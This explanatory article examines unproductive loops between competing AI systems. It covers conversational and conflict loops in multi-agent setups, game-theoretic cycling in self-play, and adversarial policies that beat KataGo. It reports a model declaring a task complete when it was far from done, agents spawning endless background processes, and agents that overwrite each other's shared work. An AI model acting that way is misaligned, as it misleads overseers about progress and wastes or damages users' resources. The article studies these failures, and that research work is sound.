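# Do competing AI systems fall into unproductive loops, and when must a human stop them?

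## What counts as an unproductive loop between AI systems

Developers train and run many AI systems against or alongside other AI systems. For example, a chess program improves by playing copies of itself, several language models debate a question and vote on the answer, and programming assistants with different instructions edit the same code. These arrangements sometimes produce skills that nobody programmed, but they also sometimes produce long exchanges in which the systems undo each other's work, thank each other over and over, or keep trying for something they cannot get. The question is which outcome to expect, and whether a person must be present to notice and stop the unproductive exchanges.

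Unproductive loops between automated systems are older than AI. Suppose two thermostats control one room. One turns on the heating below 22 degrees, and the other turns on the cooling above 20. Between 20 and 22 degrees, both run at once, and the cooler removes the heat that the heater supplies. Neither device is faulty, but together they will burn energy until somebody changes a setting or cuts the power.

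Building engineers see this in practice. UC Davis' *How TherMOOstat Helps With Cooling Controls* describes a campus room that one air unit was cooling while another heated it. Staff found this, and a thermostat that an old work order had disabled, after occupants had complained of cold 25 times in two months. Occupants do not always notice the fault, though. In *Control Freak*, the engineer Ellis (2019) compares two bad settings. With heating at 74°F and cooling at 72°F, both valves open fully and the people in the room soon notice. With both at 72°F, the valves take turns opening and closing, the room stays at 72°F, and the only signs are wasted energy and worn valves. Her remedy is a gap between the settings that the building's operator cannot remove. National Research Council Canada's *Sentence 5.2.8.5.(3)* gives the intent of a Canadian rule as making simultaneous calls for heating and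 cooling less likely.

### Terms

An *agent* here means an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, often using tools such as a web browser or a command line. *Self-play* means training or running a system against copies of itself, including past copies. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) covers its use in Go, chess, poker and video games, where it has produced strategies beyond human expertise.

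Competition can be total or partial. In a *zero-sum* game, the players' payoffs add up to zero whatever they do, so u₁(π) + … + uₙ(π) = 0 for every combination of strategies π, where uᵢ(π) is player *i*'s payoff. With two players, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, so they have nothing to bargain over. Agents that are merely *rival* want different things done with a shared resource, but some outcomes are bad for all of them and some are tolerable to all. For example, if two agents overwrite the same file all night, both finish with nothing, and a compromise would have served both better.

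A *progress measure* is a quantity outside the agents' own reports that shows whether the intended result is nearer. Agents' own reports are excluded because they can be wrong. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) had models end each message to a simulated customer with a tag for the stage the task had reached, then compared the tags with the recorded state of the simulation. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 chose the right tag in more than 90% of checks before they had acted, but in only 5.8% to 11.5% of checks in the middle of a task. GPT-6 Astra was right in every mid-task check, once the researchers had removed a formatting wrapper that their strict scoring rejected, but in only 48.1% of checks when the task was complete. Most of the errors understated progress, but some overstated it. In one run, the model declared the job done when the connection speed was 27.5 Mbps and the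 task required 200. *Loop Engineering* (2026), a paper on coordinating coding agents, uses evidence, rather than the final answer of the agent that did the work, to decide whether a task is complete.

A *stopping rule* is an automatic limit, such as a maximum number of turns or a budget, that ends a run. These limits are crude because no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will ever finish, so engineers choose a cutoff instead. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists a cap on steps (50, for example), a check for repeated actions, and a trigger for when the agent's state has not changed for some number of steps. Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, adds that every run should finish in a named state (success, nothing to do, blocked, stalled or exhausted), so that an agent that has used up its budget is not mistaken for one that has finished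 its work.

*Human supervision* means that a person watches a system and has the knowledge and authority to correct or halt it. The cold occupants at UC Davis had useful knowledge but no authority over the air units. Someone who approves every request without understanding it has the authority but lacks the knowledge.

### Four different failures

Discussions of AI systems "going round in circles" tend to mix up four things.

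In a *training cycle*, each new version of a system beats the one before it, but later versions lose to earlier ones again. This can happen in a *non-transitive game*, where A can beat B, B beat C and C beat A, as in rock-paper-scissors, or because a learner forgets how to answer an old strategy. The same strategies recur, and the developer pays for computing time that produces no lasting improvement. The running score doesn't reveal the cycle, because each version does beat its predecessor. A developer has to keep the old versions and play the newest one against them to detect it.

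A *conversational loop* is an exchange between models that continues without new content or progress on the task. In *MARG* (2024), a system in which a group of agents writes reviews of scientific papers, the leading agent would thank the others for their feedback when the work was complete, they would reply that it was welcome, it would thank them for their replies, and so on. These exchanges usually decayed into identical messages, so the developers added a check for duplicates. Researchers call such a pattern an *attractor* if conversations tend to settle into it from many starting points. Such loops mostly waste computing time, and anyone who reads the transcript can spot them. Newer models have largely stopped repeating a phrase endlessly, according to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), but loops have returned in other forms. In that study, agents with email and file access also answered harmless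 requests by starting background processes that had no end condition, which someone reading only the chat could miss.

The thermostats are in a *conflict loop*, where agents with incompatible goals repeatedly undo each other's work. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a conflict loop among copies of a model that were each told to rewrite the same program in a different language. All the work is lost, and the conflict may also damage the shared program or server. Each agent's own log can look like a normal record of obstacles overcome, so a person who instructed only one of the agents will have trouble noticing the loop. It can be found by checking the history of the shared resource or comparing the instructions given to all the agents.

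An *unreachable goal* is one that no available action can achieve, and a system can get stuck pursuing one without an opponent. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a planning program that asks a language model for a plan, checks it, and asks again if it fails the check, with no limit on the number of requests. If the model can never produce an acceptable plan, the program will keep requesting new ones, and each request costs money. This is probably the hardest of the failures to recognise from outside, because early failures at an impossible task look just like early failures at a difficult one. Telling them apart requires someone who knows the task, or a test designed for it.

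A conflict loop is also the pursuit of an unreachable goal when the only thing keeping an agent from its goal is another agent's conflicting goal. Removing the conflict solves the problem in this case, as when switching off the cooler makes 22 degrees attainable. But removing or replacing other agents doesn't help an agent whose own instructions contradict each other.

### A test for "unproductive"

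A loop is unproductive if it keeps using resources while a progress measure does not rise. Let C(t) be the total resources used up to time t, and P(t) the best value that the progress measure has reached by then. The stretch from t to t + k is unproductive if C(t + k) > C(t) and P(t + k) = P(t). P(t) is the best value so far because otherwise every upswing in an oscillating measure would count as progress.

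Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025), in *Stay Focused*, built a measure of this kind for debates between language models. Three agents with different expert roles discussed a problem for seven turns, and the researchers scored the group's current answer after each turn. If M(r) is the score after turn r, from 0 for wrong to 1 for right, the change in that turn is

FOCUS(r) = M(r) − M(r − 1).

Adding these changes up gives the net gain or loss from continuing to talk. In translation, 69.9% of debates ended with a worse score than they had after the first turn, and 13.2% ended with a better one. In StrategyQA, a set of reasoning questions, the score never changed in about nine debates in ten, with 72.2% right throughout and 18.3% wrong throughout. The agents nearly always first agreed within two turns, so most of the later talk on those questions used more computation without changing the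 score.

The rates come from Llama 3.1, a 2024 model, and may not apply to current systems. The translation score also measures closeness to a reference text, so part of the decline could be harmless rewording. A larger practical limit is that the measure requires the right answer in advance. Outside a benchmark, developers have to find a substitute, such as the number of software tests that pass.

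These debates also show that agents can be unproductive without repeating themselves. The agents often proposed small changes of phrasing, each different from the last. Eight human experts read 170 of the debates that had got worse and found that the most common problem was lack of progress, in 35% of cases. A filter for duplicate messages would miss much of this unproductive activity.

Treating all repetition as failure is the opposite mistake. A program that tries the combinations of a lock performs almost the same action thousands of times, but each failure rules out one combination. The number of combinations left is therefore a good measure of progress, even though the lock stays shut until the last attempt. Macedo describes a programming case in which a script repeatedly sends an agent the same prompt, and the agent starts each pass with an empty memory. All the progress is stored in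 files that the agent reads and changes on each pass. His criterion is that a loop is justified only if the result of one turn changes the next action.

Simple detectors run into trouble here. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a loop is present whenever the same action occurs twice within a window of W steps:

loop detected ⇔ there are i < j ≤ t with hash(actionᵢ) = hash(actionⱼ) and j − i ≤ W,

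where the hash is a short code computed from the tool and its inputs. A programmer's agent that edits a file, runs the tests, edits again and reruns the same tests would trip this rule while doing precisely what it should. The cost-and-progress test avoids that error, but somebody still has to choose k, the length of time to wait. A search can be flat for hours and then succeed. With a short k the test stops some good searches, and with a long one it pays for more bad ones.

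### Three views

People who have thought about these failures disagree about how deep they go.

One view is that groups of AI systems degenerate by default and need people to keep them on course. Anthropic comes close to this view. Its researchers let groups of agents build a computer game for twelve hours, found the results consistently poor, and wrote that in this field models "currently require significant human direction". They wrote of coordination failures in general that "nothing suggests they will fix themselves", but added that nothing suggests the failures are permanent. They proposed better training environments and better-designed systems as remedies, so the full view goes further than Anthropic's position. The view would be supported if unattended groups, with current models and ordinary stopping rules, stalled from many starting points and then recovered when a person stepped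 in. Because it is a claim about the default, a few long unattended runs with steady progress would not refute it, but a large number of them on varied tasks would.

A more hopeful tradition regards competition as a source of progress. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of Go with only one player, who has to surround as much of the board as possible. Once the player learns to put stones along the edge, there is nothing left to learn. With an opponent, the game can occupy people for millennia, because each player's improvement sets the other a new problem. The paper calls the resulting sequence of challenges an *autocurriculum*. An autocurriculum can also be one that "endlessly chases its own tail", and the paper recommends training against a large and varied set of older versions to prevent this. The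 claim to test is therefore that competition yields lasting gains if something preserves what the learners have already found. Victories over the immediately preceding version are very weak evidence for this. Better evidence would be that late versions beat all the early ones as well as outside opponents, and that a comparable system without rivals learns less.

Hou and colleagues treat endless loops as software faults to be found and repaired. They scanned 6,549 public projects that use language-model agents and confirmed 68 places, in 47 projects, where the code could loop without an effective limit. Fourteen were conversations between several agents with no cap on turns. All 68 lacked a strong limit, but this adds little support for the engineering view because the reviewers confirmed a case only if no strong limit covered it. The scan also examined code rather than runs, so it found places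 where a loop could occur. It left out agents that keep acting without progress in ways the code does not reveal, and these cases are much of what the other two views are about.

Macedo coded fifty published designs for agent loops, which gives some evidence of how practitioners see the matter. Of these, 37 named the states in which a run should end, and only one relied mainly on a human check. But he did not run the designs. The engineering view holds only if simple limits end wasteful runs without also ending many that were about to work. A spending cap can do this and still leave the job unfinished. If only a person can then finish it, the first view has a point even where the loop was easy to stop.

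## What game theory predicts when learners compete

Suppose a program learns rock-paper-scissors by training each new version to beat the previous one. If the first version always plays rock, the second learns to always play paper, the third scissors, and the fourth rock. Each version wins every game against the one before it, but after three rounds of training the program is back to its original strategy.

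The learning worked, since every step found the best possible reply. The cycle comes from the game and the rule for choosing an opponent, so mathematicians can work out in advance when such cycles occur and which changes prevent them.

### Transitive and cyclic games

*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) describes a game by a function φ(v, w), which gives the result when agent v plays agent w. A positive value is a win for v and a negative value is a loss. Swapping the players flips the sign, so φ(v, w) = −φ(w, v). For example, φ(v, w) can be the probability that v beats w, minus one half.

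A game is *transitive* if every agent has a rating f and the result is the difference between the two ratings:

φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w).

In a transitive game, a change that helps against one opponent helps equally against all of them, so a developer could in principle train against the same opponent forever. In practice, a learner that already wins nearly every game learns almost nothing from winning another. Self-play avoids this problem because the opponent is always about as strong as the learner. But Balduzzi and colleagues point out that self-play relies on the assumption that a version that beats the last one also beats all the earlier ones. This is true in transitive games but not in rock-paper-scissors.

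In a *cyclic* game, each agent's results average out to zero over all possible opponents:

∫ φ(v, w) dw = 0 for every v.

Wins against some agents therefore always come with losses against others. The paper's example is the *disc game*, in which each agent is a point v = (v₁, v₂) in a disc and

φ(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁.

This is the product of the two points' distances from the centre and the sine of the anticlockwise angle from v to w. An agent away from the centre therefore beats any agent less than half a turn anticlockwise from it and loses to any agent less than half a turn clockwise. Three agents spaced evenly on a circle around the centre play rock-paper-scissors.

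Self-play in small steps circles this disc. To do better against a copy of itself, agent v moves at right angles to the line between it and the centre, to (v₁ + ηv₂, v₂ − ηv₁), where η is the step size. Putting the new and old agents into the formula gives η(v₁² + v₂²), which is positive, so each version beats the one before. The newest version also beats the original for the first half-turn, then loses to it for the second. Every agent in the disc has an average result of zero, so no agent can improve by that measure.

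Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every game of this form is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. Few games are purely one or the other, and the mixture is hard to judge from a sample of agents. For example, someone who had seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper was the better player, and would have no sign of a cycle until they saw scissors.

### Two learners chasing each other

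Neural networks usually learn in small steps rather than jumping straight to the best reply. The *gradient* gives the direction that most improves the current result, and each step changes the weights slightly that way. The standard test for two such learners is the function f(x, y) = xy. One learner adjusts x to lower the product, and the other adjusts y to raise it. The equilibrium, where neither can gain by moving alone, is (0, 0).

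If both move at once with step size η, the new values are

x′ = x − ηy
y′ = y + ηx.

Starting from (1, 0) with η = 0.1, they go to (1, 0.1) and then to (0.99, 0.2). Squaring and adding shows where this leads:

x′² + y′² = x² − 2ηxy + η²y² + y² + 2ηxy + η²x² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²).

The squared distance from the equilibrium grows by a factor of 1.01 at every step, so the distance itself grows by a factor of √1.01, or about half a percent. After 100 steps, the learners have circled the equilibrium a little over one and a half times, and their distance from it is 1.01⁵⁰ ≈ 1.64 times its starting value.

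Smaller steps only slow the drift. As η approaches zero, the path approaches a perfect circle, which never gets closer to the centre. Taking turns does not bring the players to the centre either. If y responds to the new value of x, the quantity x² + y² − ηxy stays constant, and from (1, 0) the distance from the centre stays between about 0.98 and 1.03. Gidel, Berard and colleagues prove in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) that simultaneous steps diverge and that alternating steps stay bounded without settling.

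The paper's practical subject was generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and a second tries to tell them from real ones. Such pairs are notoriously unstable to train. The remedy that Gidel and colleagues borrowed from older mathematics is the *extragradient method*, which Korpelevich published in 1976. The method first calculates where both learners would be after an ordinary step. It then returns to the original position and moves from there, using the gradient at the look-ahead point. For xy, the look-ahead point is (x − ηy, y + ηx), so the real move is

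x′ = x − η(y + ηx) = (1 − η²)x − ηy
y′ = y + η(x − ηy) = (1 − η²)y + ηx.

The cross terms cancel again when these are squared and added:

x′² + y′² = [(1 − η²)² + η²](x² + y²) = (1 − η² + η⁴)(x² + y²).

With η = 0.1 the factor is 0.9901, and the distance after 100 steps is 0.9901⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61. The learners now spiral inwards because of the extra terms −η²x and −η²y, which appear because each learner is responding to where the other is about to be. According to *Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games* (2019), Korpelevich had already proved convergence for all games of this type. On real image networks, Gidel and colleagues report a gain of 4–6% on two standard quality scores, so the toy problem had modest practical value.

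Noise weakens the remedy. In real training, developers estimate each gradient from a sample of the data, so it is slightly wrong every time. Hsieh, Iutzeler and colleagues (2020), in *Explore Aggressively, Update Conservatively*, added random errors with variance σ² to one learner's gradient in the xy problem. The expected squared distance D then changes at each step to

D′ = (1 − η² + η⁴)D + (1 + η²)η²σ².

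With a constant step size, D levels off when D′ = D, at σ²(1 + η²)/(1 − η²). For η = 0.1 this is 1.02σ², and shrinking the step towards zero lowers it only to σ². The paper proves that changing the step size over time does not solve the problem, however small the noise. Using two step sizes does solve it, with a larger one for looking ahead and a smaller, faster-shrinking one for the move itself.

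Even the plain method turns out to be repairable. Shugart and Altschuler (2025), in *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge*, prove that ordinary simultaneous steps fail on xy if the step sizes are never negative, if they are always the same for both learners, or if they never change. Their schedule breaks all three conditions. In one step x moves forwards and y moves backwards, making its own result worse, and in the next they swap. With steps of size h the learners go from (x, y) to (x − hy, y − hx), and then to

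((1 − h²)x, (1 − h²)y).

Fifty such pairs with h = 0.1 multiply the distance by 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61, which matches the extragradient result after 100 steps with half as many gradient calculations. So two learners with exactly opposed goals may drift apart, circle forever or settle, depending on a line or two of their update rule.

### Averages that settle while play does not

A learner can also break the rock-paper-scissors cycle by remembering more than its last opponent. In *fictitious play*, which Brown proposed in 1951, each player chooses the best reply to the average of everything its opponent has played so far. Robinson proved in 1951 that the players' average strategies approach an equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves (restated in Cloud, Wang and Kerr, *Anticipatory Fictitious Play*, 2022).

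Players' moves can stay predictable even when their average converges. Suppose both players start with rock, and settle ties between equally good replies by preferring rock to paper and paper to scissors. They then play one rock, three papers, five scissors, seven rocks, nine papers, and so on. Each run is only two rounds longer than the last, so it makes up a shrinking share of the history, and the average tends to a third of each move. But an opponent who knew the rule could predict every move and win every round.

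Convergence can also be very slow. Robinson's proof guarantees only that the error shrinks at least as fast as t^(−1/(m+n−2)) after t rounds, where m and n are the numbers of moves available to the two players. For rock-paper-scissors this is t^(−1/4), so reducing the guaranteed error tenfold takes 10,000 times as many rounds. Cloud and colleagues show that when ties are broken at random, the actual error in rock-paper-scissors shrinks no faster than about 1/√t. In their proposed variant, which resembles the extragradient method, each player works out its opponent's best reply to its own average play so far, adds that reply to the opponent's history, and plays its best reply to the result. The error then falls like 1/t, but each round takes two best-reply calculations instead of one.

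Robinson's theorem covers only zero-sum games. In 1964 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley gave an example of a non-zero-sum game in which fictitious play never settles, even on average. One version is rock-paper-scissors scored so that the winner gets one point and the loser gets zero instead of losing a point. A draw still gives both players zero, so the two rivals now share an interest in avoiding draws.

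If one player starts with rock and the other with paper, and each keeps its current move when there is a tie, then after the opening round they cycle through the six pairings that produce a winner. They stay on successive pairings for 2, 4, 7, 12, 19, 29, 44 and 66 rounds. Each run is roughly one and a half times as long as the one before, so the latest run always makes up about a third of the history and keeps shifting the average.

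Both players win more often in this cycle than they would at the equilibrium. Over those 184 rounds, one wins 72 times and the other 112, with no draws. At the equilibrium, where both choose at random, a third of the rounds would be draws and each player could expect about 61 wins. Whether a process that fails to converge is unproductive therefore depends on how progress is measured. This one earns both players more points than the equilibrium would, but it does not give them a stable strategy.

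A broader result concerns *no-regret* learning. A player's regret after time t is the average amount by which the best single strategy, chosen with hindsight, would have beaten what the player actually did:

Reg(t) = max over p of (1/t) ∫₀ᵗ [u(p, z(s)) − u(x(s), z(s))] ds,

where u is the payoff, x(s) is the player's strategy at time s and z(s) is the opponent's. A no-regret rule brings this down to zero or below in the long run, whatever the opponent does. That sounds like a guarantee of good behaviour, and for each player separately it is.

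In *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) studied a large family of learning rules that favour whatever has earned the most so far but penalise putting all the weight on one choice. When two such learners play a zero-sum game that has an equilibrium using every available move, almost every path of play returns arbitrarily close to its starting point, infinitely often. Mathematicians call this *recurrence*.

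The proof tracks the differences between the total payoffs that each move would have earned. The motion of these differences preserves volume, so a cloud of starting points can stretch and bend but can't shrink to a single point. The motion also keeps a certain quantity constant, much as infinitely small steps on xy keep x² + y² constant, which prevents the path from running off to infinity. A theorem Poincaré proved in 1890 then implies the endless returns.

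If no equilibrium uses every move, the learners drop the moves that no equilibrium uses and wander among the rest. They are certain to settle only if the game has a single equilibrium in which neither player randomises. Each learner's regret falls in proportion to 1/t, so someone who checked only regret would see two learners doing almost as well as possible and could not tell that they were cycling. The theorem assumes continuous time. With steps of finite size, the behaviour can be worse, as the outward spiral on xy shows.

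A converging average can be good enough for a game-playing program, which can reproduce the average by keeping its old versions and picking one at random for each game. This doesn't carry over to image generators, where averaging the weights of successive networks gives a nonsensical model, as Shugart and Altschuler note.

### The spinning top

Rock-paper-scissors and xy are extreme cases, and people rarely play either for long. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose that the games people do play are shaped like a spinning top. Height represents skill, and the width at each height represents the amount of cycling among strategies of that skill. The bottom is narrow because there are few ways to lose to everybody. The middle is wide, with many styles that beat some of their equals and lose to others. The shape narrows again at high skill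 because very strong play leaves less room for one style to counter another.

Part of the argument is a proof that enormous cycles exist. Each strategy uses its early moves to signal an identity number and to read its opponent's. Both then look up who should win in a prearranged table, and the designated loser loses on purpose. The table can specify any pattern of wins, including a single cycle through all the strategies. In Go, each player can signal at least 1,000 bits by the order in which it fills its own half of the board, so there is a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Even tic-tac-toe allows a cycle of 47. No sensible player would use these strategies, and the paper acknowledges that their existence does not establish the shape of the top.

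Czarnecki and colleagues studied the shape experimentally. They produced about 1,000 agents per game by varying the depth and random seeds of two standard search programs, and included some agents that tried to lose. After working out the result of every pairing, they sorted the agents into *Nash clusters*. The top cluster contains every agent that appears in the equilibrium mixture for the whole set. Removing those agents and solving the game again gives the next cluster, and so on. Large clusters indicate a lot of cycling.

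In the nine real games tested, the clusters were largest at middling strength. This pattern did not appear in the disc game or in Blotto, a game popular among theorists, in which players divide resources between battlefields. However, the strategies came from two search programs with different settings, which are not a fair sample of all possible play. The hypothesis also concerns only games that people have kept playing because they reward practice.

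Human chess offers a partial check. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (Sanjaya, Wang and Yang, 2021) analyzed more than a billion recorded games and found the most cycling at ratings between 1300 and 1700. The study treats each band of similarly rated players as one strategy, so it does not capture individual styles. Where two bands had no recorded games against each other, the researchers used the result predicted by the rating formula. That formula cannot produce cycles, so using it may have removed some at very low and very high ratings, where fewer people play.

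If this picture is roughly right, it explains why developers train against large populations of opponents. Imagine three equally skilled styles that beat each other like rock, paper and scissors. A learner that faces only the rock style can win by switching to the paper style without becoming more skilled, but to beat all three it has to improve.

The equilibrium mixture of a Nash cluster at least draws, on average, with every agent in that cluster and in all the clusters below. An agent that beats every member of the cluster would also beat the mixture, so it must come from a higher cluster. A population that covers all the styles at its own level therefore forces the next agent into a higher cluster. The population needs fewer members as the agents improve, because the range of styles narrows, and a program that begins by imitating skilled humans can start at a higher level. DeepMind's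 StarCraft league followed the same principle by adding opponents that searched for weaknesses.

Czarnecki and colleagues tested this with a deliberately pessimistic learner. It started with the weakest agents in the sample, and at each step replaced the oldest member of the population with the weakest agent that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled in the real games, but above a critical size, training reached the strongest strategies in almost every case. Sanjaya and colleagues found that 50 opponents were enough in the chess data.

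No population size stopped the cycling in the disc game, which has no higher level to move to. Populations can still be useful in strongly cyclic games if the aim is a good collection of agents instead of one champion. In Blotto and a related game, Balduzzi and colleagues trained new agents against a weighted mixture of the existing ones and got much stronger collections than self-play produced. In practice, developers have to find a workable number of opponents by trial, because calculating the width of the top exactly would mean searching the entire game, which would leave nothing to learn.

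### What the theorems assume

All these results assume a fixed set of strategies, a payoff for every pairing and an exact rule for how each learner changes. Image-generating networks already fit these conditions poorly, since Gidel and colleagues point out that the games used to train them may have no equilibrium of the required kind. Language models in conversation fit even less well, because their weights normally stay fixed while they talk, nobody computes a payoff after each message, and their possible moves are all the texts they could write. The agents that kept thanking one another in *MARG* were not in a training cycle, and neither Robinson's theorem nor the recurrence result predicts whether such an exchange will stop. The theorems are more relevant when developers update language models by making them compete for a score, but even then they are mainly useful for deciding what to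 check.

Within their range, these results give little support to the idea that competing learners need somebody to watch them, because the remedy is to change the algorithm. A supervisor who halted the simultaneous learners on xy after 100 steps would save some computing time, but the pair would be 1.64 times as far from equilibrium as a pair that had never trained. An engineer who added the look-ahead step beforehand would not need to watch the run. Somebody still has to recognise the kind of game and choose a suitable rule, but that is a job for the person who designs the training, before the run starts.

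## Experiments that train game-playing systems against each other

The simplest kind of self-play, in which a program trains only against its newest version, goes back at least to a checkers program that Arthur Samuel described in 1959. It has often worked without a theoretical guarantee. TD-Gammon, for example, reached expert level at backgammon this way and surpassed the same researcher's earlier program, which had learned from experts' games. In other experiments, the learners have cycled through the same strategies or stopped improving. Some have become extremely strong while keeping a weakness that an amateur would not have.

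### How an arms race stalls

In competitive co-evolution, a method researchers explored in the 1990s, two populations of programs evolve by competing with each other. Each program's score is its record against the other population. The experimenter copies the best scorers with small random changes, discards the rest and repeats the process.

Training game-playing systems against each other can produce the cycles described in the previous section, but it can also fail because one side becomes too good. Suppose each program is a number, and the larger number wins. If one population lies between 60 and 70 and the other between 30 and 40, the stronger population wins every game between them. A 39 scores no better than a 31, and a 69 no better than a 61, so selection cannot favor the better programs in either population. Most random changes to a good program make it worse, so the stronger population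 can decline for a long time without losing a game.

In *mediocre stability*, both sides settle into weak play that neither gains by leaving. Two populations of chess programs might draw nearly every game by keeping their pieces near their starting squares. If the first clumsy attempts to attack always lose, selection removes the programs that attack. Two populations of experts could produce the same even results, so the experimenter needs outside opponents to tell weak play from strong.

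The image-generating pairs from the previous section have related problems. If the detector gets too accurate, the generator gets little information about which changes would help. In *mode collapse*, the generator produces only the few kinds of image that currently pass as real. Once the detector learns to reject those, the generator may switch to others, and the pair oscillates. Gidel and colleagues tested the look-ahead step as a remedy for this kind of oscillation.

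### Which old versions to play

Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework*, describe any self-play method by a store of past versions of the player, a rule for picking opponents from it, and a rule for adding and removing versions. They compared several picking rules on a longer form of rock-paper-scissors, in which two players play ten rounds, remembering only the last three, and the player with the higher total wins. Ties are settled at random. They saved 100 versions from each training run and had every pair play 30 times.

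| Opponents during training | Results among the saved versions |
|---|---|
| The newest version only | Each beats the one before, but nearly all swing between winning and losing against the rest |
| All past versions, with equal chances | Most versions beat most earlier ones |
| The newer half of past versions | Versions beat that half but tend to lose to those just outside it |
| All past versions, favouring recent ones | The versions cycle |
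| An equilibrium mixture of stored versions | Versions improve at first, but those after the 37th lose to versions 20 to 26 |

The researchers came up with the rule that favours recent opponents themselves. When every past version is equally likely to be chosen, the early ones play more games in total because they have been available for longer. The researchers worried that the learner would spend too much time on opponents that played almost at random, but favouring recent opponents brought the cycling back. Apparently, playing the weak early versions kept the learner from forgetting how to beat them.

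These results come from one training run per rule, although the researchers describe the runs as representative. A win rate from thirty games is also rough, with a standard error of about nine percentage points when the players are equal. The overall patterns are more reliable than the result of any single pairing.

The cycling run did about as well as the others when the researchers compared whole collections of versions instead of single ones. It did better than the run that used all past versions equally. The researchers think this is because it quickly passed through rock, paper and scissors, and a mixture of those three can reproduce almost any strategy in this game.

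The equilibrium-mixture method failed in another way when the researchers changed its settings. It adds a new version to the store only after the learner wins a certain share of its recent games. When that share was 60% of 30 games, the store grew to 332 versions and training took more than two days, 95% of it spent calculating mixtures. When the share was 85%, training ended after four minutes without adding any versions.

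Hernandez and colleagues suspect that the starting network played almost at random, which is already an equilibrium of the game. Against a perfectly random opponent, every strategy wins half its games on average. A learner would win at least 60% of 30 games by luck about 18% of the time, but at least 85% only about once in 34,000 attempts. The stricter setting was therefore a configuration error that gave the learner a practically unreachable goal. Training stopped only because the number of games was fixed, and that limit kept the wasted computation small.

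### Dota 2 and StarCraft

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five characters try to destroy each other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI trained a program called OpenAI Five for 180 days, spread over ten months. In April 2019, the program beat the reigning world champions two games to none.

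OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its newest version and 20% against past versions. The past versions were meant to prevent "strategy collapse", in which a program forgets how to play against a wide variety of opponents because a narrow set of strategies is enough to beat its previous version.

The system did not pick the old versions evenly. Each past version *i* had a quality score qᵢ, and its chance pᵢ of selection was proportional to e^(qᵢ). If the past version won, its score stayed the same. If it lost, the score fell:

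qᵢ ← qᵢ − η/(N pᵢ),

where N is the number of past versions and η was 0.01. Dividing by pᵢ prevents a version from losing ground merely because the system selects it often. If the current program beats version *i* with probability wᵢ, the expected fall per game against a past version is

pᵢ × wᵢ × η/(N pᵢ) = ηwᵢ/N.

The scores of versions that the program always beats therefore fall fastest, and the program trains more against those that can still beat it. Early in training, when the program was improving quickly, the system soon stopped using old versions. Later, it selected from a much wider range of them.

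Berner and colleagues report no run without the older opponents, so how much those opponents helped is unknown. They tracked progress separately from the training games, because a program playing its own copy wins about half the time however good it is. A separate set of computers continually tested the newest version against 83 reference programs. Most of these were earlier versions of OpenAI Five, so human opponents were a better test of whether it had missed something. OpenAI Five won 99.4% of 7,257 public games over four days, though 29 teams beat it. The wins include 3,140 games that people abandoned, and the rate without those is 99.0%.

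The wins are good evidence that competition can produce lasting skill. DeepMind's program AlphaStar similarly reached Grandmaster level in StarCraft II, another strategy game. DeepMind trained a league of agents, each to beat particular groups of the others, rather than relying on self-play alone. Hernandez and colleagues explain that some were *exploiters*, which targeted the weaknesses of specific agents and did not have to do well against any others.

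An exploiter can be a poor player in general. Czarnecki and colleagues note that very weak strategies can beat a particular opponent, and they cite AlphaStar's exploiters and the tricks people found against OpenAI Five as examples. Exploiters are useful in a league because a program that trains against them can learn to counter strategies it might never meet by playing only itself.

### A weak player that beats KataGo

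Go seemed a good candidate for a game in which self-play leaves no serious gaps. Programs play it far better than people, the rules allow few kinds of action, and the game is zero-sum. The spinning-top picture also predicts little cycling among very strong players.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attackers against a frozen copy of KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Each attacker learned only from its own moves and used KataGo's neural network to predict the replies. Each attacker started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as its results improved.

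The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo's network alone, without its usual search through possible future moves. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. After the researchers added a rule against early passing, the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

They trained another attacker against the repaired program, and it found a deeper fault. In Go, a group of stones is captured when the opponent completely surrounds it. The attacker got KataGo to form a large ring, then surrounded and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

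This *cyclic attack*, named after the ring of stones, won 97.3% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which would take over an hour per move on good home equipment, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

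The attacker beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, whom KataGo beats, so the three form a rock-paper-scissors loop. If a sample contained only these three players, the method of Czarnecki and colleagues would put them all in the same Nash cluster, even though KataGo is far stronger than the other two in ordinary play. The researchers' own sample came from two search programs and was unlikely to include a specialist like the attacker, so the narrow top they found may partly reflect which players they sampled.

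### Attempts to repair the weakness

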